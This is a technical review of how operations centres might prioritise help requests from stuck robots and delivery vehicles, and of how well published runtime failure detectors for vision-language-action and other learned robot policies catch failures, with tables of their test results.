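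The rule uses only elapsed time, so it gives some protection even when the starting score is wrong. It suits problems whose harm builds up slowly, such as a blocked traffic lane. In a video posted on 20 May 2026, a driver was stuck at a traffic light behind two Waymos that were not moving. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* reports that she waited 50 minutes and ten green lights before calling 911. That would be one green light every five minutes, which is unusually slow, so the figures may be rough.

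It is not clear whether either Waymo sent a help request. Under the rule above, a request that started at 2 points would have reached 52 after 50 minutes, far above a new request scored at 10. If the figures are roughly right, either the cars sent no request, the software did not raise a request's rank enough, or someone answered but couldn't get the cars moving.

### Why one growth rate is too slow

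A nine-minute wait is too long for a robot on railway tracks. In the example with a train due within 30 minutes, there is a 30 percent chance that the train has already come by then. If a worker then needs six minutes to reach the robot, the total wait is 15 minutes and the chance of a collision rises to 50 percent.

Aging at a single rate also does less than it seems to. When all requests gain points equally fast, the gap between any two that are already waiting never changes. Suppose a request scored 10 arrives five minutes after the robot's. Three minutes later, the robot's request has risen from 2 to 10, but the other has risen to 13 and will stay three points ahead. The robot's request can pass only those that arrive more than eight minutes after it:

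(10 − 2) ÷ 1 point a minute = 8 minutes

If every request gains 4 points a minute, this handicap shrinks to two minutes. But a robot standing safely on a pavement gains points just as fast, and genuinely urgent requests lose most of their advantage over older ones. As the rate rises for all requests, the queue gets closer to first come, first served.

The growth rate can instead depend on location. If requests from a pavement gain 0.1 points a minute and those from a railway crossing gain 4, a request that starts at 2 takes 80 minutes to reach 10 on the pavement but only two minutes on the crossing. The software can set the rate using a map of the tracks, even if the robot hasn't recognised them. It also needs the robot's position, which may be a few metres out, so the danger zone should extend a little beyond the rails.

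### What happens when the queue is nearly full

Queueing theorists call a closely related rule accumulating priority. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) studies a version in which every patient starts at zero and gains points at a rate set by their urgency. It compares this with fixed priorities, where the more urgent patient always goes first.

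The table applies their formulas to one staff member who takes a minute per request on average. The growth rates are 3, 2 and 1 points a minute, and all the extra work in the busier case comes from the least urgent requests.

| Average wait in minutes | Fixed, 70% busy | Accumulating, 70% busy | Fixed, 99% busy | Accumulating, 99% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 55 |
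| Middle | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 82 |
| Least urgent | 7.0 | 3.8 | 297 | 162 |

At 70 percent, accumulating priority nearly halves the longest average wait and adds only about a minute to the wait for the most urgent requests. At 99 percent, it makes the most urgent requests wait 55 minutes instead of one and a half, because the minor requests have waited so long that their scores are close to those of the urgent ones. A surge of minor requests, like the one in the San Francisco blackout, could therefore delay help for a robot on a railway even if the robot's score grows three times as fast as theirs.

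Oz and colleagues propose keeping the least urgent class behind all the others when the load is high, while the other classes still accumulate points as they wait. This lets the urgent requests through, but the lowest class can wait without limit. That is acceptable for robots that are safe, but not for one whose danger the software has missed. Aging protects requests that the software has scored too low, but it can delay correctly scored urgent requests, which fixed priorities would protect. A busy operations centre can't have the full benefit of both.

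A crossing is easy to find on a map, so a robot that stops on one should get the highest fixed priority immediately. Aging is better suited to places where the danger is harder to predict. *Lowest priority waiting time distribution in an accumulating priority Lévy queue* (2016) mentions another variant, which moves a request into a higher class after a set time. That time could be five minutes in a traffic lane and an hour on a pavement.

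### Deadlines

A growth rate suits danger that increases smoothly, but a train makes the danger rise suddenly. If the next train is due in 12 minutes and a worker needs nine minutes to reach the robot and lift it clear, the operations centre has three minutes to send someone. After that, the worker would still be on the tracks when the train arrives, so the only safe option is to get the railway to stop the train. If nobody knows when the next train is due, the centre should call the railway at once.

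Some ways of scheduling around deadlines don't suit a robot on railway tracks. The scheduler in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) minimises weighted lateness, which is the minutes past each deadline multiplied by the importance of the task. This makes sense for hospital deliveries, where ten minutes late is usually worse than five, but on a railway one minute late can be as bad as an hour. The paper also tests a rule that holds a robot back unless idle staff are available to load and receive its delivery, whereas staff should interrupt what they are doing to help a robot on a crossing.

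*Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of remotely guiding automated vehicles through roadworks, also treats waiting as a limit on the whole operation. It suggests that the number of requests one person can handle depends largely on how long the vehicles can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

Dahiya builds such limits into route planning by giving each location a maximum waiting time. The planner chooses a route, the waits along it and the stretches where a person will help, so that the robot never exceeds a limit. If the limit at a crossing were zero, the planner would not schedule a wait for help there, but the robot could still break down on the tracks.

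### Ranking robots by how much help would achieve

Ranking requests by waiting time is not always right. If all requests take equally long and each one's delay does a fixed amount of harm per minute, the best order starts with the request whose delay does the most harm per minute. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies this 1956 result, known as Smith's rule, to questions from AI agents. Aging, which raises a request's priority as it waits, becomes useful when the harm accelerates or the software may have misjudged it.

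Another method in Dahiya's thesis also considers what help would achieve. For each robot, the software calculates the hypothetical fee per period of an operator's time at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good. This fee is called the Whittle index, and operators go to the robots with the highest positive values. A robot can get help before it breaks down if trouble is likely.

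In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the resulting cost was mostly within 5 percent of the lowest possible. In larger simulations, with up to 50 robots, the method did better than every alternative tested. The worst alternative was to wait for faults and then send operators to the stuck robots, choosing robots at random when there were too many for the operators to help at once.

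The simulation always gave the software each robot's true fault status, so these results do not cover silent failures. Each stuck robot also incurred the same penalty per step wherever it was. The model allows a different penalty at each point on the route, so a company could set a very high one for crossings. But it does not record how long a robot has been stuck, so the index is the same after one minute as after 50.

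A more serious problem in a case like Miami is that the index depends on how likely an operator is to get the robot moving again. If a hardware failure had disabled the robot's wheels, that chance would have been close to zero, and the software could have assigned the robot no operator. To avoid this, the model would have to include other kinds of help, especially a call to the railway.

### Scoring the request again

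Rescoring means recalculating a request's priority when the facts change. In Miami, the delivery driver's reported call should have prompted rescoring even if the robot had sent only a routine alarm, because the driver knew the robot was on the tracks.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could rescore vehicles frequently. Each vehicle sends a short message containing the nearby map, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. A language model then rates the need for intervention from 0 to 10, where 0 is safe and efficient, 5 is safe but inefficient, and 10 is an immediate safety problem.

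By those definitions, a robot stopped on empty tracks might score about 5, because nothing is about to hit it. The score would rise to 10 only after the robot detected a train. In tests, FleetAgent took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, and a train at 60 mph covers nearly 400 feet in that time. On a railway, the software would have to score the danger before the train comes into view, using the timetable or the crossing's warning signals.

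The warning could also go directly to the train. In 2024 testimony, the NTSB suggested that links between vehicles and trains could alert train operators to danger at crossings. A robot that has lost power can't send that alert, so the operations centre would have to send it, using the robot's last known position.

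## Failure detectors for learned robot policies: what they catch and miss

Dahiya's simulations gave the scheduling software each robot's fault status, but in practice a person or a program has to find the fault. This is especially hard when a robot runs on a vision-language-action model, because it can fail when nothing is broken. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers have built runtime monitors, separate programs that watch a robot while it works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. They have tested these monitors mostly on robot arms handling household objects in laboratories and simulations, so how well the monitors would work in an operations centre is a guess.

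### Why a failing robot can look fine

A vision-language-action model predicts a robot's next few movements from the latest camera images and an instruction, then predicts again once the robot has carried out some of them. Developers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so it learns which movements tend to follow which images. It always outputs movements, even when they don't serve the task, and they can look as smooth as those in the recordings.

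*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows simulated robots that missed an object with the gripper but still went on to the placing movement. It puts the success rates of vision-language-action models at 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. Conventional planning software can report that it has found too few usable paths, as in Motional's patent, but a vision-language-action model doesn't produce a count of usable paths.

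An obvious substitute is the model's confidence. Some models build each movement from a series of small choices and assign a probability to each one. Gu and colleagues turned these probabilities into four measures of uncertainty and tested them on a real robot arm doing unfamiliar tasks. They graded each measure by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in percent, that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A coin toss would get 50, and the four measures got between 46 and 54, so they were useless as warnings.

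### SAFE: a score from inside the model

The network's internal features were more informative. These are the long lists of numbers that it computes just before it settles on a movement. When Gu and colleagues plotted them for one model in simulation, the failed runs drifted into the same region of the plot, whatever the task. Their detector, SAFE, learns to recognise that kind of drift:

1. The developers run the robot many times, record the features at each step, and label each whole run a success or a failure.
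2. A small second network, g, turns the features at each step, e, into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The running total of these numbers is the failure score.
4. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
5. When the robot is working, SAFE raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

score after t steps = g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … + g(eₜ)

Another version replaces the running total with a network that has a memory of earlier steps. Each version adds less than a millisecond of computing per prediction.

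Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation on ten long household tasks and eight shorter ones, and on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They kept some tasks out of training to see whether SAFE would work on new ones. They compared it with alternatives including the confidence measures, the spread among several sampled movements, and the distance between the current features and those stored from earlier runs.

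On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78, against 74 for the best alternative. On the real arm, it scored 87 on familiar tasks but 64 on unseen ones, where the best alternative scored 60. A score of 64 is better than chance, but it means that when a successful run is paired with a failed one, SAFE rates the successful run as the likelier failure more than a third of the time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

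Gu and colleagues compared all the runs of a task at the same early cut-off, because differences in run length would have inflated every detector's score. In one of the simulators, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time is up. Without the cut-off, a program that only counted seconds would have separated the two perfectly.

To measure delay, Gu and colleagues had people watch videos of failed runs and mark when they would have stepped in. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier than that. With one model, it flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. An alarm that early is more like a forecast that the robot will struggle with the scene, since it can't be a response to a mistake. The forecast is useful to an operations centre, but it calls for a different response than a dropped pan does. Other failed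 runs looked plausible to the human viewers until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues think those are hard for any detector to catch.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Most of these detectors set it by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of past successful runs.

Suppose a developer has 99 successful runs and will accept false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs. The developer notes the highest score that each run reached, sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest, and takes the 95th as the threshold. In general, with n runs and a false-alarm target of α, the position to take is

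(n + 1) × (1 − α) = 100 × 0.95 = 95

rounded up if it is not a whole number. This works because a new successful run, if it comes from the same conditions, is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking that it forms with the other 99. Only five of those places are above the 95th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 100.

SAFE's threshold changes during the run because scores naturally climb as a task goes on. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of the successful runs plus a margin.

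The 5 percent is an average over all the possible sets of 99 runs, so with any one set the true rate could easily be 3 percent or 8 percent. Stricter targets need more data. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 successful runs, and a 0.1 percent target requires at least 999. New runs must also resemble the old ones. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false alarms exceeded their target in three of five sets of tests.

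A more serious limitation is that the method guarantees nothing about missed failures, because its calculation uses no failed runs. If a detector's score were a random number unrelated to the robot, conformal calibration would still hold its false alarms to 5 percent, but the detector would catch only 5 percent of failures. A developer's claim that a monitor is "calibrated to 5 percent" therefore does not indicate how many dangerous situations it misses. A guarantee about missed failures would require calibrating on failed runs as well, and even then it would cover only failures like those in the calibration data.

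Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, most alarms can be false. Suppose a fleet carries out 10,000 tasks a day and fails at 100 of them, and the detector catches 80 of those failures. It would also flag 5 percent of the 9,900 successful runs, which is 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Triage software would have to pick out the 80 real failures from 575 alarms, and a robot in trouble could wait behind several that are working normally.

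### Sentinel: comparing plans and judging progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that needs no failed runs for training. It combines a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images and video, with a test of whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other.

The consistency test compares consecutive plans where they overlap. Suppose a robot plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight, and then plans another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. If the old plan passes a cup on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may well hit the cup.

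A direct comparison of two plans would raise many false alarms, because both routes may be fine and the software picks between them partly at random. Sentinel instead samples a large batch of possible plans each time and measures the statistical distance, D, between the old batch and the new one. It then adds up the distances:

consistency score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The running total catches both a robot that constantly jitters slightly and one that abruptly reverses its plan. Agia and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

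The vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and must answer "ok" or "failure". It needs the video. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image from a box-closing task, it labeled every run a failure, including the successful ones. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues rely on the consistency test for anything urgent.

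The researchers tested Sentinel on smaller models, each trained for one task, rather than on vision-language-action models. Simulated robots pushed a block, closed a box and covered an object, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair. The researchers changed the objects' size or position to provoke failures. They compared Sentinel with detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene was, how much the planned movements varied, or how well the model could reconstruct its own movements.

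| Test | Consistency test alone | Vision-language model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box, successful runs wrongly flagged | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a real chair, failures caught | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pushing a real chair, average time of alarm | 9.8 s | 12.9 s | 9.6 s |

All three detectors that looked for unfamiliar images raised a false alarm whenever the robot succeeded with a box of a new size. An unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure when the robot is meant to handle new scenes.

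The consistency test did worst on robots that failed steadily, by stalling, drifting away or following a wrong plan. It caught 44 percent of such failures in simulation, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent. This is the best argument for combining the two, although the combined detector also produces the false alarms of both.

Catching ten out of ten failures on the chair is encouraging but thin evidence, because a detector that catches only 74 percent of failures would still catch all ten about one time in 20. The alarm times count from the start of the run, not from the mistake, so they don't show how quickly the detector reacted. An alarm at 9.6 seconds could have come one second after the robot went wrong, or eight.

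Changing the task is a harder test than changing the size of a box. When Gu and colleagues tried the consistency test on vision-language-action models doing unseen tasks in simulation, it scored 85 with one model, slightly better than SAFE, and 48 with another, no better than chance. They sampled only ten plans at a time, compared with 256 in Sentinel's own tests, because large models take too long to produce more. The smaller sample may partly explain the poor result, but it is also what would be practical for a company to use.

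### Finding the moment of failure, and predicting it

SAFE's training labels are crude because each one covers a whole run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, even the grasp is labeled a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) try to locate the failure within the run without asking people to mark it.

The Hide-and-Seek detector learns from two comparisons. First, the highest score in a failed run has to exceed the highest score in a successful run, so the detector must find at least one moment that is worse than any harmless hesitation. Second, within a failed run, the software treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the trouble, and the average score after that point has to exceed the average before it. Like SAFE, the detector reads the model's internal features, and it takes about a millisecond per step.

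Park and colleagues compared it with SAFE and with Sentinel's consistency test on unseen tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes not flagged, so random guessing again scores 50.

| Model and tasks | Consistency test | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 62 | 78 | 83 |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 49 | 80 | 89 |
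| π0.5, another simulated set | 59 | 64 | 71 |
| π0.5, real arm moving cubes | Not tested | 80 | 91 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | Not tested | 88 | 97 |

The new detector scores best in every comparison, but its own developers ran the tests. SAFE also looks much better on a real arm here than it did in its original test. The two tests used different measures, robots and tasks, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how SAFE would perform on another robot.

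All of these figures come from high false-alarm targets. Park and colleagues averaged their results over targets of 15, 20 and 25 percent. At 20 percent, the imaginary fleet with 9,900 successful runs a day would produce 1,980 false alarms. A company would presumably choose a lower target and miss more failures as a result.

Park and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as a monitor on the simulated tasks with OpenVLA. It reached 71 percent and took 2.3 seconds per step. Their rule counted a run as failed if the model flagged even one frame, which heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. They also used a fairly small model, so this is weak evidence against the approach in general.

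Hide-and-Seek still works from the robot's present and past states. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a scene can look normal until the robot makes a bad movement. For example, a cup near the edge of a table and a robot arm beside it look fine until the arm swings. Their monitor, ReAP, has two parts. A visual detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure. A predictor uses the same scene and the robot's planned movements to estimate what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after those movements, then scores that estimate on the same scale. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

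With OpenVLA in simulation, ReAP's first alarm came on average a third of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. The most accurate alternative, a monitor called FIPER, averaged four fifths of the way through, but its balanced accuracy was 81 percent, against 77 for ReAP. When a robot is about to spill something, the earlier alarm may be worth the lower accuracy.

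On a real robot, ReAP reached 71 percent for folding cloth, 90 percent for stacking plates and 80 percent for picking up cubes, after training on runs of each task. It added about 14 milliseconds to each prediction. To check whether the predictor used the planned movements, the team swapped them for movements from another run of the same task, and balanced accuracy in simulation fell from 76 percent to 67 percent. In the real-robot tests, the team only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the results do not show whether anyone could have used the warnings to prevent a failure.

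### Steady pursuit of the wrong object

How much these detectors help depends on how robots fail. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 193 of 893 failed runs by Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model, in a simulated kitchen. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in 19 percent. In another 53 percent, it attempted the right action but failed physically, as when a pitcher tipped out of a cabinet after the robot let go. In nearly all the rest, it ran out of time while still making progress.

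In the wrong-target failures, the robot moves smoothly but acts on the wrong object. Asked to turn on the rear-left burner, it turned the front-left knob. Asked for a tool to peel a cucumber, it lifted a knife and left the peeler in the drawer. The robot looks just as competent when it gets the order of steps wrong. Told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir, it put in one piece and began stirring.

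A consistency test is very unlikely to catch the burner error, because it compares the robot's plans with each other and not with the instruction. A robot that has settled on the front-left knob plans to reach for that knob at every step, so the distances between its successive plans stay close to zero. It may well get a better score than a robot that hesitates before turning the correct knob. Lowering the threshold would make this worse, because the alarm would go off for the hesitant robot first. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) gives a similar example of a robot confidently putting an object in the wrong place, and relies on the vision-language model to catch such cases.

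Nobody seems to have tested all these detectors on Shen and colleagues' categories, so the table is a judgement based on each detector's inputs.

| Kind of failure | Share | Consistency test | SAFE and Hide-and-Seek | ReAP | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 24% | Unlikely to notice | Only if the features reflect the mismatch | Unlikely if the scene allows several instructions | Likely, if it identifies the object |
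| Lost order or progress | 19% | Unlikely to notice | Possible | Possible | Likely, if it keeps track of the steps |
| Physical failure | 53% | If the plans become erratic | Likely for familiar kinds | Likely for familiar kinds, perhaps in advance | Likely, but slowly |

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek have some chance of detecting a wrong target because they read the features of a model that has received the instruction. But if the model has in effect misidentified the knife as a peeler, its features may closely resemble those of a correct grasp. Triage software that relies on a car's own description of the scene has the same weakness.

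ReAP has a different problem, which is that neither of its parts receives the written instruction in the published design. The same video of a robot turning the front-left knob can show a success or a failure, depending on which burner somebody asked for. ReAP can do well in tests where each scene goes with one task, because the scene then reveals the task, but in a real kitchen one scene goes with hundreds of possible requests.

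That leaves the vision-language model, which can compare the instruction with the scene. Shen and colleagues built such a supervisor, RoboHarness-Zero, which makes its own list of steps from the instruction. About every eight seconds of robot motion, it checks whether the robot is working on the right object and has made progress on the current step. As the robot approaches an object, for example, progress can mean that the gripper has come at least two centimetres closer. If the robot stalls or picks the wrong target, the supervisor first rewords the instruction and may later take over the arm briefly.

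With GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, the robot completed 141 of 200 simulated scenes, up from 115 without supervision. In the peeler case, the supervisor noticed that the peeler was still in the drawer and asked the robot for the one with the green handle. The robot delivered the knife anyway, and the supervisor had to guide the gripper to the peeler. Repairing a failure is harder than noticing it, and the supervised robot completed only six of the 20 scenes in which it had chosen a wrong target without supervision.

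The share of stalls that the supervisor catches is unknown. It raised a stall alert in 35 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both with and without help, but Shen and colleagues caution that this figure counts alerts, and that measuring missed stalls would require independent labels for every real stall. The supervisor also raised false alarms, once telling the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

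The supervisor is also slow. It sent an average of 71 requests to the vision-language model per run, and waiting for the answers took up 87 percent of the total time. A simulated kitchen can presumably be paused during the wait, but a real pan would keep heating. Faster models will help, but waiting still takes up most of the time, even though GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the GPT-4o that Agia and colleagues used.

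### A failed task and a dangerous one

Even a detector that caught every failed task would not tell a company which robot to help first, because these detectors estimate whether a robot will complete its task, not whether anyone will get hurt. Developers label each training or test run by its outcome, so a dropped sponge and a dropped pan of boiling water each count as one failure. A run in which the robot swings a knife past somebody's face on the way to the cutting board would count as a success, and SAFE would learn to treat that movement as normal.

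A rough measure of urgency would multiply two things:

urgency = chance of failure × harm if it fails

Take a robot that is folding a towel with a 90 percent chance of failure, and another that is carrying boiling water with a 20 percent chance. If a spill would do 100 times as much harm as a badly folded towel, their urgencies are

towel: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

boiling water: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Software that ranks the robots by their chance of failure would first send help to the one folding the towel. The numbers are invented, but that ranking would be wrong for any spill more than four and a half times as harmful as a bad fold.

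The raw scores are less suitable for ranking robots than these percentages. SAFE's running total is not a probability, and it grows with the number of steps, so a robot on a long task can have a higher score than one that has just started doing something dangerous. Each score is meant to be read against the threshold for that point in that kind of task, so an operations centre learns very little by comparing two robots' raw scores.

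Sentinel's distinction between urgent and less urgent failures would be risky to use in triage software. Agia and colleagues want erratic behaviour detected quickly, because a robot that jerks about can knock things over or hurt someone, but they say that failures of progress do not need immediate intervention. That is reasonable for an arm that has stalled above a table. But the robot that lit the wrong burner was also behaving consistently, and if someone had left a tea towel on that burner, a delay of seconds would have mattered. The delivery robot in Miami stood still on a railway crossing, which is a failure of progress by Sentinel's definition, so triage software that used this distinction would have ranked it as routine.

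RoboHarness-Zero comes a little closer to judging danger, because its supervisor can take over earlier than usual after a dropped object or an unsafe movement. But its main results measure how many tasks were completed, and a supervisor could raise that number without making anyone safer.

A separate estimate of harm would need different information, such as what the robot is holding, how hot or sharp it is, and who is within reach. Some of this is easier to obtain than a good failure score. The word "stove" or "knife" in the robot's instruction, like the words "school bus" in Austin, would be enough to rank its alarms higher or to have a person check on it even without an alarm.

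## Fleet-DAgger and learned urgency scores when conditions change

A failure detector scores one robot at a time. A company with 100 robots and ten staff also needs a rule for assigning staff to robots based on those scores, and it may want the robots to learn from the help they receive. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, developed such a rule in *Fleet-DAgger*. They believe theirs was the first formal study of several people teaching many robots at once, and papers on newer systems still cite it.

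The rule depends on scores that software has learned from past situations. When the robots meet situations that differ from those, which is called distribution shift, the scores can become wrong without any obvious sign.

### How the software assigns people

In Fleet-DAgger, all the robots run the same policy, the network that picks each robot's next action. When a person steers a robot out of trouble, that person's actions become training data for the whole fleet. At each time step, the software assigns people as follows:

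1. It gives every robot a priority score and sorts the robots by it.
2. A person who is resetting a robot stays until the reset is finished, and a person who is steering one stays for a set minimum time.
3. After that, the person stays only if the robot's priority is still high.
4. Each free person goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

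The fifth rule saves labour, but a robot in a silent failure would score zero and stay alone while staff sat idle.

Hoque and colleagues tried several ways of calculating the score. Their own, called C.U.R., combines three signals. The constraint signal shows whether the robot is already in a state it can't leave by itself, such as lying on the floor. Uncertainty measures how much the actions output by several networks, each trained on a different subset of the data, disagree. Risk is another network's estimate of how likely the robot is to violate a constraint later. C.U.R. ranks robots that have violated a constraint first, then those whose uncertainty is above a threshold, then those whose risk is above a threshold.

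This order suits the study's goal of getting as much work as possible from each hour of human effort, because a fallen robot does no work until somebody picks it up. It would be a strange way to rank danger. A humanoid lying harmlessly on a carpet would come before one about to fall down a staircase, and a robot about to crash under a confident policy would wait behind every robot whose policy was uncertain. The constraint signal is also only yes or no, so a robot stuck on a pavement would rank equally with one stuck on a railway crossing.

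### What the experiments found

The main tests simulated 100 robots for 10,000 time steps, with ten trained programs acting as the human supervisors. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three test environments, and its return on human effort, roughly successes per unit of supervisor time, was up to 8.8 times as high.

Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors only reset robots that had failed. The table gives successes, with resets in brackets.

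| Task | Help assigned at random | Uncertainty first, then constraint | C.U.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 746 (340) | 618 (570) | 771 (289) |
| Four-legged robot walking | 207 (232) | 257 (109) | 257 (64) |
| Robot hand turning a cube | 7,360 (2,954) | 3,032 (1,765) | 6,033 (2,344) |

C.U.R. did well on the walking tasks, but giving help at random produced a robot that was better at turning the cube. Ranking by uncertainty first did worse than random help on two of the three tasks, though it may also have led to fewer requests for help. So a learned score doesn't always beat random selection, even when conditions stay the same.

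Results also depended on the number of supervisors. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. On the walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did.

In the physical test, two people looked after four robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target. C.U.R. beat the alternatives on every measure, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to learn from camera images than from a simulator's exact measurements. They also point out that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so networks trained on their choices can disagree when nothing is wrong.

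Both tests also assumed that a person understands a robot's situation immediately and can switch between robots without delay. Remote assistants can't do either.

### What later systems use instead

Newer systems still use a few people to improve many robots, but most have changed what triggers their help. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot in which one operator looked after two robots. A model uses the camera image to check whether the robot has finished its current step, and calls the operator if the robot doesn't finish in time.

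In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One person walked among the robots, reset them and pressed a key when a robot needed rescuing, and the other took control remotely through a virtual-reality headset. A learned predictor could also signal that a robot needed rescuing. The largest fleet is in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), where up to 96 robots learned from their own successful runs without new corrections from people. Their success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

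The most direct test of the older signals is in *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026). Its system uses a general-purpose model to estimate, from video and the written instruction, how much of the task the robot has completed, and calls a person when progress drops sharply or stalls. The paper compares this system with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when a situation looks new or risky. On a real robot arm, after two rounds of training, the policy trained with the progress signal had a higher success rate in three of four tasks (80 against 55 percent, 40 against 25, and 90 against 80) and a lower one in the fourth (45 against 50). Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so a five-point gap is a difference of one run.

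ThriftyDAgger often called for help during runs that were going well. Its signals also depend on the policy, so each policy update can make them outdated, whereas task progress means the same thing under any policy. But a progress signal reacts only after something has gone wrong, and a stall can last several seconds before it triggers a call. Li and colleagues say this limits the signal's use where the stakes are high.

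### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

Networks trained on similar data tend to disagree about situations that were rare in the data. Using disagreement as a warning therefore assumes that dangerous situations look unfamiliar. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this assumption in a simulation where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted what the camera would show after each push, and the researchers compared their disagreement with the actual error in the block's predicted position.

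When the floor became slippery partway through a run, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks ignoring motion. Each network received the last three camera frames, which would have revealed a sliding block. When the researchers replaced the two older frames with copies of the newest, removing all signs of motion, the predictions were about as accurate as before. In training, the block had moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the networks weren't trained to predict how it slid. They all missed the slide, so their predictions didn't disagree. Khan and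 Šiljak expect a more varied set of networks to have the same problem if none of them used the motion, but they haven't tested this.

The experiment used small, lightly trained networks on one simulated task, and those networks predicted images, whereas Fleet-DAgger's propose actions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test closer to Fleet-DAgger, which sampled several actions from a single model and used their spread as the warning. On the scale where a coin toss scores 50, the spread averaged 81 across twelve sets of altered simulated tasks, but it scored 48 in one set, where objects were in new positions. A plausible reason is that the robot consistently reached for the old position.

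Khan and Šiljak found that, in normal conditions, disagreement identified the hardest moments fairly well one step ahead. Agia found that networks estimating the value of a robot's actions disagreed about ten times as much on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. Disagreement works when the input looks new, but it can miss changes that aren't visible, such as a floor becoming slippery.

One simple signal did change on the slippery floor, where the gap between what the networks predicted and what the camera then showed roughly doubled. This gap can be measured only after the robot has moved, which is too late to help choose that movement, but a one-step delay in the warning would matter very little to an operations centre.

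### Risk estimates outside their experience

A risk estimate can also fail when the software treats a new situation like a familiar one. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a real robot arm to avoid spilling an open bag of Skittles. Their software predicts the result of each proposed movement, estimates whether the robot could still avoid a spill afterwards, and overrides the movement if not. It learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the robot picking up the bag and spilling Skittles.

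The software worked well with Skittles. A badly trained policy spilled them in 11 of 15 runs without the software and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The software also prevented spills with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth when the researchers replayed a movement known to cause them.

Then they tried M&M's, which come in a stiffer, more papery bag. The software didn't prevent spills with either the classic or the peanut variety. With the classic bag, it started to intervene before the sweets fell out, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues think it recognised the new bag as a similar object and so predicted that it would move like the old one. If triage software used the same estimate, it would rank the robot as routine until just before the spill.

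Fleet-DAgger's risk estimate was trained on even fewer bad examples. The initial data contained 63 constraint violations in 19,938 steps for the four-legged robot and 47 in 19,954 for the robot hand. An estimate trained on 47 dropped cubes may predict similar drops, but there is little reason to trust it with a heavier cube.

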